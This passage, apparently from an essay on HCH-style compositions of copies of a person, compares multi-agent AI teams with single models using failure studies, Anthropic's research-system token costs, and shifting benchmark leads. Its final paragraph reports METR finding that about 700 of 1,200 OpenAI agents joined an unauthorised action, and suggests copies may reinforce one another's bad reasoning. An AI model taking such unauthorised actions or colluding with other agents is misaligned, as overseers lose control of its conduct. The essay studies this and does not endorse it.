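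According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its people are capable. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either.

A list of failures has no single-agent baseline, though, so it can't show whether one agent would have done better on the same task. Some of the 14 failures also depend on how the teams were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator, and that losing the conversation history or repeating a step doesn't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Copies in HCH keep their own context, so they would avoid some of these failures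 but be more exposed to others, such as withheld information.

### A developer's own figures

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working Anthropic product. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans a search and has helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 research different parts of the question at the same time. Anthropic says this team did 90.2 percent better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test of research questions.

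The team also used far more compute. By Anthropic's count, such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic attributes much of the gain to the extra tokens. But the comparison doesn't show how well one agent would do with four times its usual token budget, or how well four separate agents would do if they voted on an answer. The test is internal, so outsiders can't run those comparisons. The result is still useful to a customer who wants a better answer and can afford it.

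### The best single model keeps changing

A team that beats the best single model may not stay ahead for long. In early February 2026, a composed system by the independent developer Johan Land led on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it within days.

Something similar happened on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Google's AI co-mathematician, also a composed system, reached 48 percent in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September. The two scores come from different versions of the set, because in June its publisher, Epoch AI, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. This may explain part of the jump, since even a perfect solver would have scored well below 100 percent in May if many of the old reference answers were wrong.

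Some of these "single" models are compositions themselves. Dang and colleagues note that leading developers reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematical olympiad with systems that used models trained for "parallel thinking", which means following several lines of reasoning at once. Deep Think is one of them. So on ARC-AGI-2, a composition that a developer had trained into its product overtook the one Land had built from the outside. This result counts against Land's particular arrangement, but hardly against running many attempts.

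Compositions also improve when their underlying model improves. The solver-and-grader loop by Dang and colleagues scored 55.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about $41 a problem. A simpler version of the loop scored 52.6 percent with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, at about $3 a problem. With Gemini 3 Pro, the loop scored about 2 percentage points higher under expert grading than the Deep Think model that had reached gold-medal standard. Google's Aletheia, using a newer Deep Think, later overtook the loop.

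A developer restricted to human models couldn't count on this kind of help. A faithful model of Hugh improves only until it matches Hugh, while competing single models keep improving. A team of his copies that beat the best single model one year could easily lose to a newer one the next.

### What carries over to copies of a person

None of these systems is a composition of faithful human models. The agents went through reinforcement training, often on the skills that the tests measure, such as writing code and using tools. Some teams mix several models. No study in this section compares its team with the best person imitated, because the models don't imitate anyone in particular.

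The results that depend least on training should carry over best to Hugh's copies. The copies too would waste effort on a task whose steps must be done in order, and they too would leave things out of their messages, though perhaps different things. The formula for the best of N attempts holds for any worker whose attempts vary and whose results a program can score.

The longer run's weak result is less likely to carry over to models that imitate people. An agent that gains almost nothing from a second six hours may be repeating the same ideas, whereas a person would often use the time to rethink the problem or sleep on it. If a model imitated such a person well and stayed faithful for that long, a single copy with the same compute as a team would be much harder to beat than the single agent was in Wang and colleagues' work.

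Using many agents doesn't ensure good conduct either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in one unauthorised action, which is evidence that copies do not automatically restrain one another. Copies of Hugh would start with his scruples, which those agents lacked. But if one copy talks itself into something Hugh would later regret, the copies it asks for advice could accept the same argument.
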